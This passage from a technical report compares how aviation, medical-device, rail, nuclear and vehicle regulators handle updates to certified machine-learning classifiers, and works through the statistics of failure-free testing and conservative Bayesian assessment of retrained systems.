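On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA drafted them in response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the consultation was to last three months and that the proposal covers AI-based assistance and teaming between people and AI. A classifier that advises the crew is a form of assistance. The specifications are generic. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build them into the rules for each branch of aviation.

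EASA (2026) published the third concept paper in draft on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. Unlike the earlier papers, the draft covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also explores advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

These additions widen the range of systems under discussion, but a system that uses reinforcement learning does not necessarily keep learning in service. A developer can train it by trial and error in a simulator, then freeze its weights before installing it. The runway classifier uses a conventional learning method, but its weights keep changing in service.

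### Learned and learning systems in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started later and prefers to learn from individual projects. It hired a chief scientific adviser for AI in June 2022 and released its roadmap in August 2024, according to an FAA presentation (2024). One of the roadmap's principles is to use existing rules wherever they suffice.

Another separates *learned* AI, the FAA's term for locked systems, from *learning* AI, which keeps adapting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's concern that a learning system may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA will concentrate its first approvals on models that are not updated after deployment.

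The runway classifier does not fit either term exactly. Each monthly version is a learned system, but the product as a whole changes as often as a learning system that updates slowly. If the manufacturer submits every version as a design change, which could mean twelve applications a year, the authority can examine each one before any aircraft uses it. If the aircraft adjusted the weights itself after each landing, it would no longer match the approved configuration after its first flight.

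In meetings with manufacturers, the FAA has described the properties of a trained model that applicants should turn into requirements. Two are close to the statistical quantities in an acceptance test. The *expected error* is a statistical measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, and the *level of confidence* is a quantitative assessment of how good its output is. The FAA also wants to know how the model behaves outside its intended operating conditions, how much small input changes alter the output, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Applicants must provide evidence about the deployed system itself.

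This is closer to an error bound than anything in DO-178C, but it isn't the bound the runway manufacturer needs. The list, as Bezzecchi and colleagues give it, contains no numerical limit, sample size or confidence level such as 95%. Each applicant proposes these for its own system.

### A common standard that is still unfinished

Manufacturers want one standard that both authorities accept, as both accept DO-178C. EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE International formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The committee's first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), set out what a standard for machine learning would require. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America.

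SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to the FAA in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. The annual report that EUROCAE (2026) published in June 2026 still lists ED-324 among the standards under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target for two companion documents, a report on reinforcement learning and a report with supporting information.

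The first edition will apply only to levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. Once it is published, a manufacturer whose classifier could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure will therefore still have no agreed standard to follow. The first edition will also start with offline supervised learning. The draft covers requirements, data, training, verification and transfer to the aircraft's computer.

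EASA worries that the standard will come too late for its rulemaking, and the FAA objects that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluating the deployed product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, urge the authorities to adopt the standard anyway, because companies may otherwise have to certify everything twice.

### What the first approvals look like

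The best-documented case is a small neural network from the American company Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot can ignore the advice, and Collins and the FAA classified the function at level D, the lowest level with any objectives. The published account comes from an interested party, since Cofer works for Collins.

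Collins began with a paper that described the network, its intended operating conditions, the training data and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how the company could show that the network complied with existing requirements. They recorded the agreement in a formal *issue paper*, which the FAA uses for questions that the rules do not settle. This one applies to several of the FAA's minimum standards for equipment. The network was only one part of a larger program, but the FAA did not relax any requirements for that reason.

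The table above shows how modest this first step was. A minor failure is allowed up to once in 1,000 flight hours, a million times as often as a catastrophic one, and level D has 26 objectives where level A has 71. The account by Bezzecchi and colleagues gives no error rate for the network. The task was also unusually easy to test. Because the network imitates an existing algorithm, Collins could in principle run that algorithm to get the right answer for any input. A camera classifier has no such reference, so someone has to label every image.

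PilotEye, made by the Swiss company Daedalean and the American company Avidyne, is more similar to the runway classifier. It uses a neural network to spot other aircraft, birds and similar hazards in camera images. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected approval by the end of 2024 or early in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing later, still expected the first formal European approvals of machine learning by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 paper names no approved product and describes AI assistance to aircrew as something the industry is exploring.

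Daedalean also did a year-long study for the FAA of a camera-based system that used neural networks to help guide landing aircraft to the runway. The company analysed flight tests and took the system through the W-shaped process. The research led to a report but did not result in a certificate.

Airport security has moved faster with learned detectors. In January 2026, SeeTrue (2026) announced that the European Civil Aviation Conference, an organisation of national aviation authorities, had certified its software for finding prohibited items in baggage scans. The approval covers a particular algorithm on two named scanner models. It allows airports to show the operator an image only when the software raises an alarm, so no one looks at the image of a bag that the software wrongly clears. The miss rate therefore matters more than almost any other measure, but the announcement gives neither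 a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. The United States keeps its own performance standards for explosives detection secret because an attacker could use them to learn what the machines miss.

### Process evidence and error rates

The traditional argument for process evidence is that testing cannot confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so nothing better is available. This argument is strong at level A, where the authorities do not yet accept machine learning. At the levels where they do, a direct test is feasible. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for a major failure, takes 300,000 failure-free hours. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would collect them in one year. Showing that the rate is below the limit for a minor failure takes 3,000 failure-free hours.

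Aviation already certifies at least one safety-critical function in this way. American guidance on automatic landing requires the manufacturer to show that the probability of touching down less than 200 feet beyond the start of the runway is at most one in a million, and it sets a similar limit for landing too far to one side. Manufacturers simulate large numbers of landings in varying winds and use flight tests to validate the simulation. This precedent shows that a certification rule can set a maximum error rate, although images of obstructed runways are harder to simulate than wind.

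A better argument for process evidence is that the measured error rate can't be trusted without it. A bound from 2,995 images doesn't hold if some of them were also in the training set, if the labels are wrong, or if the test team photographed obstructions only in daylight. None of these mistakes would be visible in the test result. Only records of how the team collected, labelled and separated the data can reveal them, and learning assurance requires such records. Process evidence is also needed for the transfer from the training computer to the aircraft, where a difference in arithmetic could change the classifier's outputs even if the weights stay the same.

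A careful process can still produce a poor classifier. A team can document every image but train a network that misses one vehicle in fifty, and the safety engineer needs that rate to work out how much the crew must catch. Process evidence connects each line of conventional code with an intention, but that connection is mostly missing in a neural network, so compliance with the process is weaker evidence about the product. The FAA is therefore right to ask for expected error and confidence, and EASA similarly requires generalisation bounds. Neither authority has yet turned its request into a standard acceptance test.

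The difference matters more when updates are frequent. When the runway manufacturer retrains the network, most of the process evidence carries over because the team, tools and data-handling procedures are unchanged, but the error bound does not. An authority that relied mainly on process evidence could approve the twelfth version of the year with little extra paperwork, while knowing no more about its miss rate than about that of an untested network from the same team.

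## How do medicine, nuclear power, rail and road transport treat a changed system?

Outside aviation, regulators also have to decide which changes to an approved system need a fresh review, and what evidence is enough for the rest. Their rules compare as follows:

| Rules | A change needs a fresh review if | Evidence about performance |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and no authorised change plan covers it | Tests and pass marks that the manufacturer proposes and the FDA reviews |
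| EU AI Act | it affects compliance or the intended purpose, and the provider did not plan it at the first assessment | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, with no figure |
| EU railways | the company making the change judges it significant for safety | Accepted codes of practice, comparison with a similar system, or a risk estimate |
| US nuclear plants | it more than minimally raises the likelihood of an accident or malfunction, or meets one of several other criteria | An engineering evaluation |
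| UN vehicle rules | it affects a system that has type approval | The tests in the regulation for that system |

None of these rules sets a sample size or confidence level for an updated classifier. They differ mainly in who chooses the test and whether an update must meet a fixed standard or only match an earlier version.

### Equivalence to a device already on the market

Most moderate-risk medical devices enter the American market through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer must show that the device is *substantially equivalent* to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. High-risk devices instead go through premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to demonstrate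 safety and effectiveness directly. A third route, De Novo, is for devices that have no predicate but do not need premarket approval.

Equivalence is a relative standard. If the predicate finds 87% of blocked vessels, as ContaCT did, the natural benchmark for a new device is 87%, rather than a limit derived from the harm a missed blockage causes.

A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. Retraining a diagnostic classifier can easily fall into the first category. As in aviation, monthly retraining might therefore require twelve applications a year.

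### A change plan approved in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a way around this, the *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP). The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The August 2025 version of the FDA's guidance explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The agency intends to extend the idea beyond AI, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general.

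Both the August 2025 version and the original of December 2024 call for three parts, which the original describes in detail.

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the device should reach after it. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, such as retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adapting the device to a particular group within the approved patient population. The intended use must stay the same. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to issue updates, whether software will install them without human review, and whether all devices will receive the same update.

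The *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The test data must be separate from the training and tuning data, and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer specifies the performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. An update has to reach its own target and preserve the specifications it was not meant to change. The second requirement would catch the runway update that halved the false alarms but missed 40 unlit vehicles, provided the test set contained enough unlit vehicles.

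The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how one change affects another, and describes the cumulative effect of making them all.

If the runway classifier came under these rules, the only modification in its plan might be monthly retraining on new images from the same camera to reduce false alarms. The protocol might require at most one miss on 4,742 fresh scenes of occupied runways, which bounds the miss rate at 1 in 1,000, and a lower false-alarm rate on scenes of clear runways. The impact assessment might list the risk that most new images come from daylight landings, and include a minimum number of dusk scenes in the test as the mitigation. Adding an infrared camera would be outside this plan and would probably need a new application.

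The FDA authorises such a plan before the later weights exist, so it approves a test rather than the weights themselves. The manufacturer then runs the test, records the result and decides whether to release the update. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. The FDA warns that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court injunction.

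The FDA will also consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic changes. Plans may cover local adaptation too, where the device changes differently at each hospital, which multiplies the testing. If the runway classifier adapted to each of 50 airports, there would be 50 sets of weights, each with its own miss rate, and bounding each rate separately with the failure-free test would take about 150,000 occupied runways in total.

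### What the change plan leaves open about error rates

The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each update with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original matters because a series of small losses in performance, each acceptable relative to the previous version, can add up to a large one. Statisticians call this *bio-creep*.

The guidance sets no maximum error rate, confidence level or number of updates, so the protection depends on the criteria in each plan. In one of the guidance's examples, as Healthcare Dive describes it, software in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while "maintaining or increasing" its sensitivity. An ordinary significance test can show that there are fewer false alarms, but a test that finds no significant fall in sensitivity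 does not show that sensitivity has been maintained. If the manufacturer tried each version on a separate group of 100 unstable patients, such a test would usually fail to detect a drop from 90% to 85%. The plan therefore has to state the largest acceptable loss of sensitivity, known as a *non-inferiority margin*, and require a test with enough patients to rule out a larger loss.

Comparing a very reliable classifier with its earlier versions provides little information. Suppose the original runway classifier misses 1 in 5,000 occupied runways and an update misses 2 in 5,000. On 4,742 scenes, the original would miss about one on average and the update about two, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. A plan that relied only on comparisons might therefore let the miss rate double unnoticed, so the main safeguard is the fixed limit of 1 in 1,000.

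Repeated submissions also increase the chance of a wrong pass. If a manufacturer submitted twelve candidates in a year, each exactly at the limit, and tested each on fresh data with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 46%. The FDA guidance has no rule for limiting this combined risk and does not tell manufacturers to set one. A manufacturer could still do so in its protocol, for example by making each test stricter.

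Retesting can also weaken the guarantee. The FDA says the manufacturer must not install an update that fails its criteria, but allows another test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A broken camera in the test rig would be a fair reason to retest. If manufacturers always found such a reason after a first failure, a classifier at the limit would get two attempts, and its chance of passing would rise from 5% to almost 10%.

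When the manufacturer next applies for clearance, it has to summarise the changes already made and the device's current performance, but the FDA does not intend to re-review whether changes made under the plan were adequate. The FDA does limit how these changes affect other products. A manufacturer that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version cleared before any changes under the plan. A modified version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Gradual losses in performance under one company's plan therefore cannot immediately lower the standard for its competitors, but they could do so once the FDA clears the modified version.

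The FDA treats the evaluation of updates as an open research problem, and its *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a programme to develop methods.

Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a change plan. The available information included a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%, but these figures do not measure how strict the plans' tests were. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suggest that unidentified barriers are holding manufacturers back. The cost of the tests may be one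 of them, since a plan removes the need for repeated applications but manufacturers must still collect fresh test cases.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. Providers of high-risk systems, which include safety components of many regulated products, must complete a conformity assessment before sale, and Article 43(4) requires a new one after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

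Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after sale, changes to it and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider cannot know the future weights, so in practice it would have to describe the learning procedure and the range within which performance may vary. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply as it changes.

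It isn't obvious whether a classifier that the manufacturer retrains in the laboratory and releases monthly "continues to learn" in this sense. This may not matter much, because the general definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment.

The Act sets weaker statistical requirements for an update than a good FDA plan would. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare in the instructions the accuracy and the measures they used. But the Act does not specify how many cases a provider must test, or whether the declared figure should be an average or an upper bound. A provider could meet the wording by declaring an overall accuracy of 99.5%, which does not measure the miss rate.

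The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, had entered into force on 27 July and postponed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Even then, Article 43(4) will not apply directly to cars, trains or aircraft. The Act leaves their requirements to each sector's own legislation, and the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation. EASA's rules would therefore cover updates to the runway classifier.

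### "At least equivalent" in rail and nuclear power

French railway law requires that a change leave the system's safety "globally at least equivalent" to what it was before. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) groups this rule with the FDA's substantial equivalence, because both rest on the belief that a new system is no worse than an existing one. The paper reports that practitioners in several industries use this idea, but that nobody seemed to have defined it formally or studied what it implies for an assessment.

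"Globally" refers to the overall level of safety, so a change may increase one risk if it reduces others by at least as much. By that standard, the variant of the runway update that missed 4 of the 100 unlit vehicles would be globally equivalent to the old version, because it had fewer misses elsewhere and the same total.

It is hard to show by testing that an updated classifier is at least as good as the old one. If engineers know that the old classifier's miss rate is 0.0005 and want to show with 95% confidence that the new one's is no higher, they need 5,990 demands without a miss. An update exactly as good as the old version would pass only 5% of the time, because the test is designed to reject a classifier at the limit 95% of the time. For an update to pass reliably, it has to be much better than the old version, or the engineers have to accept a slightly higher miss rate. An assessor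 can also argue from prior confidence that the new system is no worse, but then needs a way to combine that confidence with the old system's record.

The EU's common safety method for railways requires the company making a change to first decide whether it is significant, by considering how serious a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, and how easily staff could monitor or reverse it. The company must also consider recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant at the time. This criterion, called *additionality*, prevents a company from avoiding review by dividing a large change into small ones. It would suit monthly retraining well, because a company assessing its twelfth update would also have to consider the previous eleven.

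An independent body assesses the company's analysis of any significant change. The company can show that a risk is acceptable by following accepted codes of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one, or by estimating the risk explicitly. For a technical failure that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the target rate is the same as in aviation, 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, which is far lower than testing can demonstrate.

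Nuclear plants offer an unusually good case for comparing an old system with its replacement. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of engineers replacing a protection system designed for one plant, while its function and surroundings stay the same. Most software reuse lacks this continuity. Manufacturers often cite experience with similar systems in other industries, where differences in use can undermine the comparison.

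American law lets a nuclear operator make some changes without asking the regulator first. Under section 50.59 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, the operator needs approval if, among other things, a change would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions. NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the Commission has endorsed, sets the limit at a doubling where engineers have calculated the likelihood. This limit would be generous for a classifier, because a single update could raise the miss rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 without exceeding it, although the other criteria might still require approval.

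British practice relies more on testing the actual release. For Hinkley Point C, EDF proposes 50,000 tests of the final version of the software. By the same logic, a later version would need its own 50,000 tests, unless engineers could show that the change could not affect the protection function. Repeating the tests is feasible for software that changes every few years, but hardly for software released monthly.

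### Proven in use

Many industries follow IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that contain electronics or software. It assigns each safety function a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4, and each level has a range of permitted failure probabilities. Developers usually support a claim about software by using the methods the standard recommends for its level. They can also argue that existing software is *proven in use* because it has run for long enough without failing.

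Annex D of Part 7 of the standard gives guidance on how much history this takes. The table below shows its figures for systems that act on demand, as reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). The last column shows the smaller number that the rule of three gives for the upper end of each range.

| Level | Permitted failure probability per demand | Failure-free demands in Annex D, 95% confidence | Demands needed to show the upper end only |
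|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 30,000 |

Annex D requires ten times as much because its figures are for the lower, more demanding end of each range. The runway classifier's roughly 100 demands a month would be too few even for SIL 1, and the count restarts with each new version.

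Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, object that companies want to "just put in the numbers" from their operating records without checking whether the formula applies. The formula applies only if future inputs have the same distribution as the recorded ones, the failure probability stays constant, and someone detected every failure.

They insist that the distribution be identical, not just similar. Some software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. Suppliers' records usually omit this mode because it isn't part of normal operation. If a customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will repeatedly fail to perform its safety function, even though all its other inputs match the record.

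They also consider a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logged about 100 million hours without a failure. To treat these hours as independent trials, the client would have to count the whole sequence of events between switching the computer on and off as one input. Such a sequence, with its exact timing, almost never repeats. The log therefore covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and nobody can show that future use will resemble it closely enough. Ladkin points out that Annex D nonetheless describes its approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems.

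A locked image classifier meets some of these conditions better than an operating system does. If it handles each image separately and keeps nothing in memory, earlier demands cannot affect later ones. Ladkin and Littlewood accept the method for nuclear protection systems that return to the same initial state after each use. The classifier is more likely to fail the condition on detecting failures, because crews may not report every miss.

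Daniels and Tudor reject much of this statistical approach, even when it is used carefully. They imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. This is a convincing argument against counting hours, but less so against testing on random demands. Testers who drew 2,995 dates at random from a four-year cycle would have an 87% chance of including 29 February. The long record is misleading because its hours all come from one stretch of the calendar. The record of a runway classifier used only in summer would be misleading for the same reason.

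Daniels and Tudor disagree with Ladkin and Littlewood about whether software can have a useful failure rate, but the rule they apply to updates follows from Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions. Under that rule, any change restarts the count unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data.

### Software updates on the road

In countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. Carmakers can later send new software to millions of vehicles overnight, after which the vehicles may no longer match the approved type. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, addresses this by regulating how manufacturers manage updates. The EU has required compliance for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024.

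The authority audits the manufacturer's update process and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For every update, the manufacturer must record which vehicles it is for and whether it affects any system with type approval. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or ask for more tests. An identification number in the vehicle links the installed software to the approval. This makes it possible to tell which version a test result belongs to, which a purely statistical account leaves out.

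The regulation also requires that a vehicle be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails or stops halfway. This protects against a faulty installation, but not against new weights that install correctly and make the classifier detect fewer pedestrians.

Evidence about performance comes from tests required by the regulations for individual systems. Under UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking, testers run each scenario twice, and a third time if one run fails. The car passes the scenario if it succeeds in two runs. The regulation also caps the share of failed runs, at 10% for pedestrian tests. A car that randomly failed one run in twenty would pass any given scenario 99% of the time. These tests show that the system can brake for a pedestrian under set conditions, and they would expose an update that had broken it. They cannot distinguish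 a system that fails once in 100 demands from one that fails once in 1,000.

The United States has no equivalent approval step. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the road safety agency can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, so the evidence against a bad update may come from cars already on the road.

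## Does the record of the old version count as evidence for the new one?

By the time the runway manufacturer proposes its thirteenth version, the airline has a year of records from the first twelve. The failure-free test doesn't use these records, so it takes 2,995 demands whether the earlier versions were excellent or terrible. Approval rules based on equivalence rest on the intuition that a good predecessor is a reason to expect a good successor. An assessor needs a prior for the new version to quantify that intuition.

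### The worst prior that the beliefs allow

Bayesian inference weights the prior probability of each possible miss rate *x* by the probability of the test results at that rate, which is (1 − *x*)ⁿ for *n* demands without a miss. A test with no misses therefore shifts probability towards low rates. Few assessors could defend a complete prior, but a single statement such as "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000" is easier to defend.

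Infinitely many priors are consistent with being 90% sure that the runway classifier's error rate is at most 0.0001. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) finds the one that leads to the worst conclusion, which here is the lowest probability, after a test with no errors, that the classifier is within its limit of 0.001. That prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.0001, because any lower rate would fit a clean test better and gain more weight. The other 10% can lie anywhere above 0.0001, and the prior puts it just above 0.001, where the classifier breaks the limit but has the best chance of passing the test. If the 10% lay far above the limit, a clean test would soon rule it out.

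The worst prior therefore has only two points. Write θ for the stated confidence, ε for the rate it refers to and *p* for the limit. As Zhao and colleagues prove, *n* demands without a miss then guarantee that

Pr[miss rate ≤ *p*] ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and *p* = 0.001, this reaches 95% after 830 clean demands, just over a quarter of the classical 2,995. With θ = 0.1, it takes 5,710. No amount of testing can support a limit below ε, because the assessor never expressed any confidence in a lower rate.

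The worst prior depends on the question. The *expected miss rate* is the average of the possible miss rates, weighted by their probabilities, and it equals the probability that the classifier misses the next demand. Its worst prior again puts 90% of the probability at a miss rate of 0.0001, but the miss rate that gets the other 10% changes as the test goes on. Before any test, that miss rate is 1, meaning the classifier misses everything, and the expected miss rate could be as high as 0.1. After 2,995 clean demands, it is about 0.00045, and the expected miss rate is at most 0.00011. Zhao and colleagues warn against using the worst prior for one question to answer another, because the answer will be too optimistic.

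The formulas above assume independent test cases, an assumption that *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) removes.

### "No worse than the old version" as a probability

Littlewood and colleagues used CBI to give "at least equivalent" an exact meaning. Call the old system A and the new one B, and write pfd for each system's probability of failure on demand. The assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse is

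P(pfd_B ≤ pfd_A) = *c*.

In the simplest case the assessor knows the old system's pfd exactly and calls it *p*_A. With probability *c*, the new system fails at most that often. With probability 1 − *c* it is worse, and since the assessor has said nothing about how much worse, the cautious assumption is that it fails every time. The expected pfd is then at most *c* × *p*_A + (1 − *c*) × 1, so

E[pfd_B] ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*_A)*c*.

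For an old classifier that misses 1 in 10,000 and a confidence of 99%, the bound is about 0.0101. The old record contributes 0.0001 of this, and the 1% doubt contributes 0.01, a hundred times as much. If the old classifier never missed, the bound would still be 0.01. With a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need to be 99.91% confident to bring the bound down to 0.001.

Doubt about the old system raises the bound further. If the assessor is only 99% sure that the old pfd is at most 0.001, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse, the two doubts add up to 11%, and the expected pfd could be as high as 0.111.

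The expected value is a strict measure because it fully counts the small chance of a useless classifier. The runway requirement, read as a Bayesian statement, is easier to meet. If the old miss rate is known to be within the limit and *c* is 0.99, then the new one is within the limit with at least 99% probability, and the update could go into service without testing. If the assessor is only 95% sure of the old version, the guaranteed probability drops to 94% and the update narrowly fails. An assessor who accepts this argument relies almost entirely on *c*.

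### What clean tests of the new version add

The first few tests lower the bound sharply because the total-failure scenario is easy to refute. In the example with the bound of 0.0101, a hundred demands without failure reduce it to about 0.00014. Any further reduction depends on what the assessor believes about the old system. Littlewood and colleagues computed the following bounds for *c* = 0.9, using arbitrary inputs for illustration.

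| Belief about the old system | Highest expected pfd of the new one after 1,000 clean demands | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% sure that its pfd is at most 0.001 | 0.00104 | 0.00100 |
| The same, and 50% sure that it never fails | 0.00036 | 0.000037 |
| A complete distribution with a mean of 0.001 | 0.00067 | 0.00026 |
| 50% sure that it never fails, otherwise the same distribution | 0.00025 | 0.000028 |

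In the first row, the bound can't fall below 0.001, even after infinitely many clean tests. The assessor has said that the old system is probably no worse than 0.001 and that the new one is probably no worse than the old. Both statements would still be true if both systems were exactly at 0.001, and no finite test can rule that out.

This floor disappears if we believe the old system might be perfect. That belief can be reasonable for a short program that engineers have verified line by line, but it is hard to defend for a neural network, and impossible to defend once the old version has missed a single runway. The third row is therefore the better model for a classifier. It also has a floor, at about 0.0001, because the 10% doubt includes the possibility that the new version is worse in just those cases where the old one was exceptionally good.

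Whether the old record saves any testing depends on *c*. In one comparison by Littlewood and colleagues, an assessor who is 90% confident of the improvement needs 100,000 failure-free demands to support a pfd of 0.000114, while a classical test at 99% confidence needs about 40,000. An assessor who is certain of the improvement needs 100,000 to support a pfd of 0.000026, while the classical test needs 175,000. The comparison is rough because the two methods support different kinds of claim, but at 90% the assessor would do better to ignore the old record and run the classical test.

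### Why the old version's distribution is an optimistic prior

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the distribution of the old version's miss rate as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. The prior looks cautious because it gives no credit for any improvement.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the old version's miss rate is either 0.0001 or 0.01, with equal probability. Retraining leaves the rate unchanged in the good case and reduces it from 0.01 to 0.001 in the bad case, so the new version is certainly no worse. It then handles 1,000 demands without a miss. If the assessor reuses the old version's prior, a clean run is almost impossible in the bad case, so the assessor concludes that the good case holds and expects a miss rate of 0.0001. Under the correct prior, the bad case has a miss rate of 0.001 and a 37%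 chance of a clean run, so it remains quite likely and the expected miss rate is 0.00036.

The improvement turned a terrible classifier into a mediocre one, which testing is less likely to expose. The shortcut's relative error grows with the length of the test. With one of the distributions that Littlewood and colleagues use, the shortcut gives an expected probability of failure on demand of 0.00047 after 1,000 demands without a failure, close to the true worst case of 0.00050. After 100,000, it gives 0.0000089, but the true worst case is 0.000026, almost three times as high.

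### Retesting after a failure and a fix

Whenever a program fails its test and someone repairs the fault, the tester faces a small version of the update problem and must decide how long the next test should be. Littlewood and Wright (1997) took up this question in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, after discussions about a reactor's protection system that had to be shown, with 99% confidence, to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.001.

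The old version's failure is evidence about the repaired program. A program that fails on its first demand is probably a poor one, and its developers may have made other mistakes. Treating the repaired program as new and repeating the same test ignores this evidence, so it is less cautious than it seems, even though it gives no credit for the demands that the program handled before it failed.

Littlewood and Wright instead use the whole history as evidence. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every probability of failure on demand (pfd) from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and calculate how many further clean demands would restore the required confidence. They also consider requiring a 99% probability that the system will handle its next 46 demands without failure. Meeting either requirement initially takes 4,602 clean demands.

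| First failure on demand | Further clean demands to show a pfd below 0.001 | Further clean demands to predict 46 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the first requirement, the test that follows a late failure is shorter than the original, whereas under the second, the next test is always longer. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second because operators care about how the system will perform, and 99% confidence in a bound does not limit how badly it might perform in the remaining 1% of cases.

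In their rules, Littlewood and Wright do not count the repair as an improvement, because the fault may have contributed almost nothing to the probability of failure on demand (pfd). They also assume that the repair did no harm. They admit that this assumption is not cautious enough, since a bad fix could raise the pfd by any amount, and they leave that problem unsolved.

This gap is decisive for a retrained network. Suppose the runway classifier misses on demand 2,500 of its test and the manufacturer retrains it. The first kind of rule allows at most one miss in 4,742 demands, so it would require only 2,242 more. It would count the old weights' 2,499 successes as evidence for the new ones. A tester should require at least the full 2,995 demands, and more if the failure came early.

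Classical and Bayesian statisticians also disagree about extending a test after a miss. Classical statisticians object that it makes a classifier that should fail more likely to pass. For Bayesians, the conclusion depends only on the prior and the results, regardless of how the tester decided when to stop, so the choice of prior matters more.

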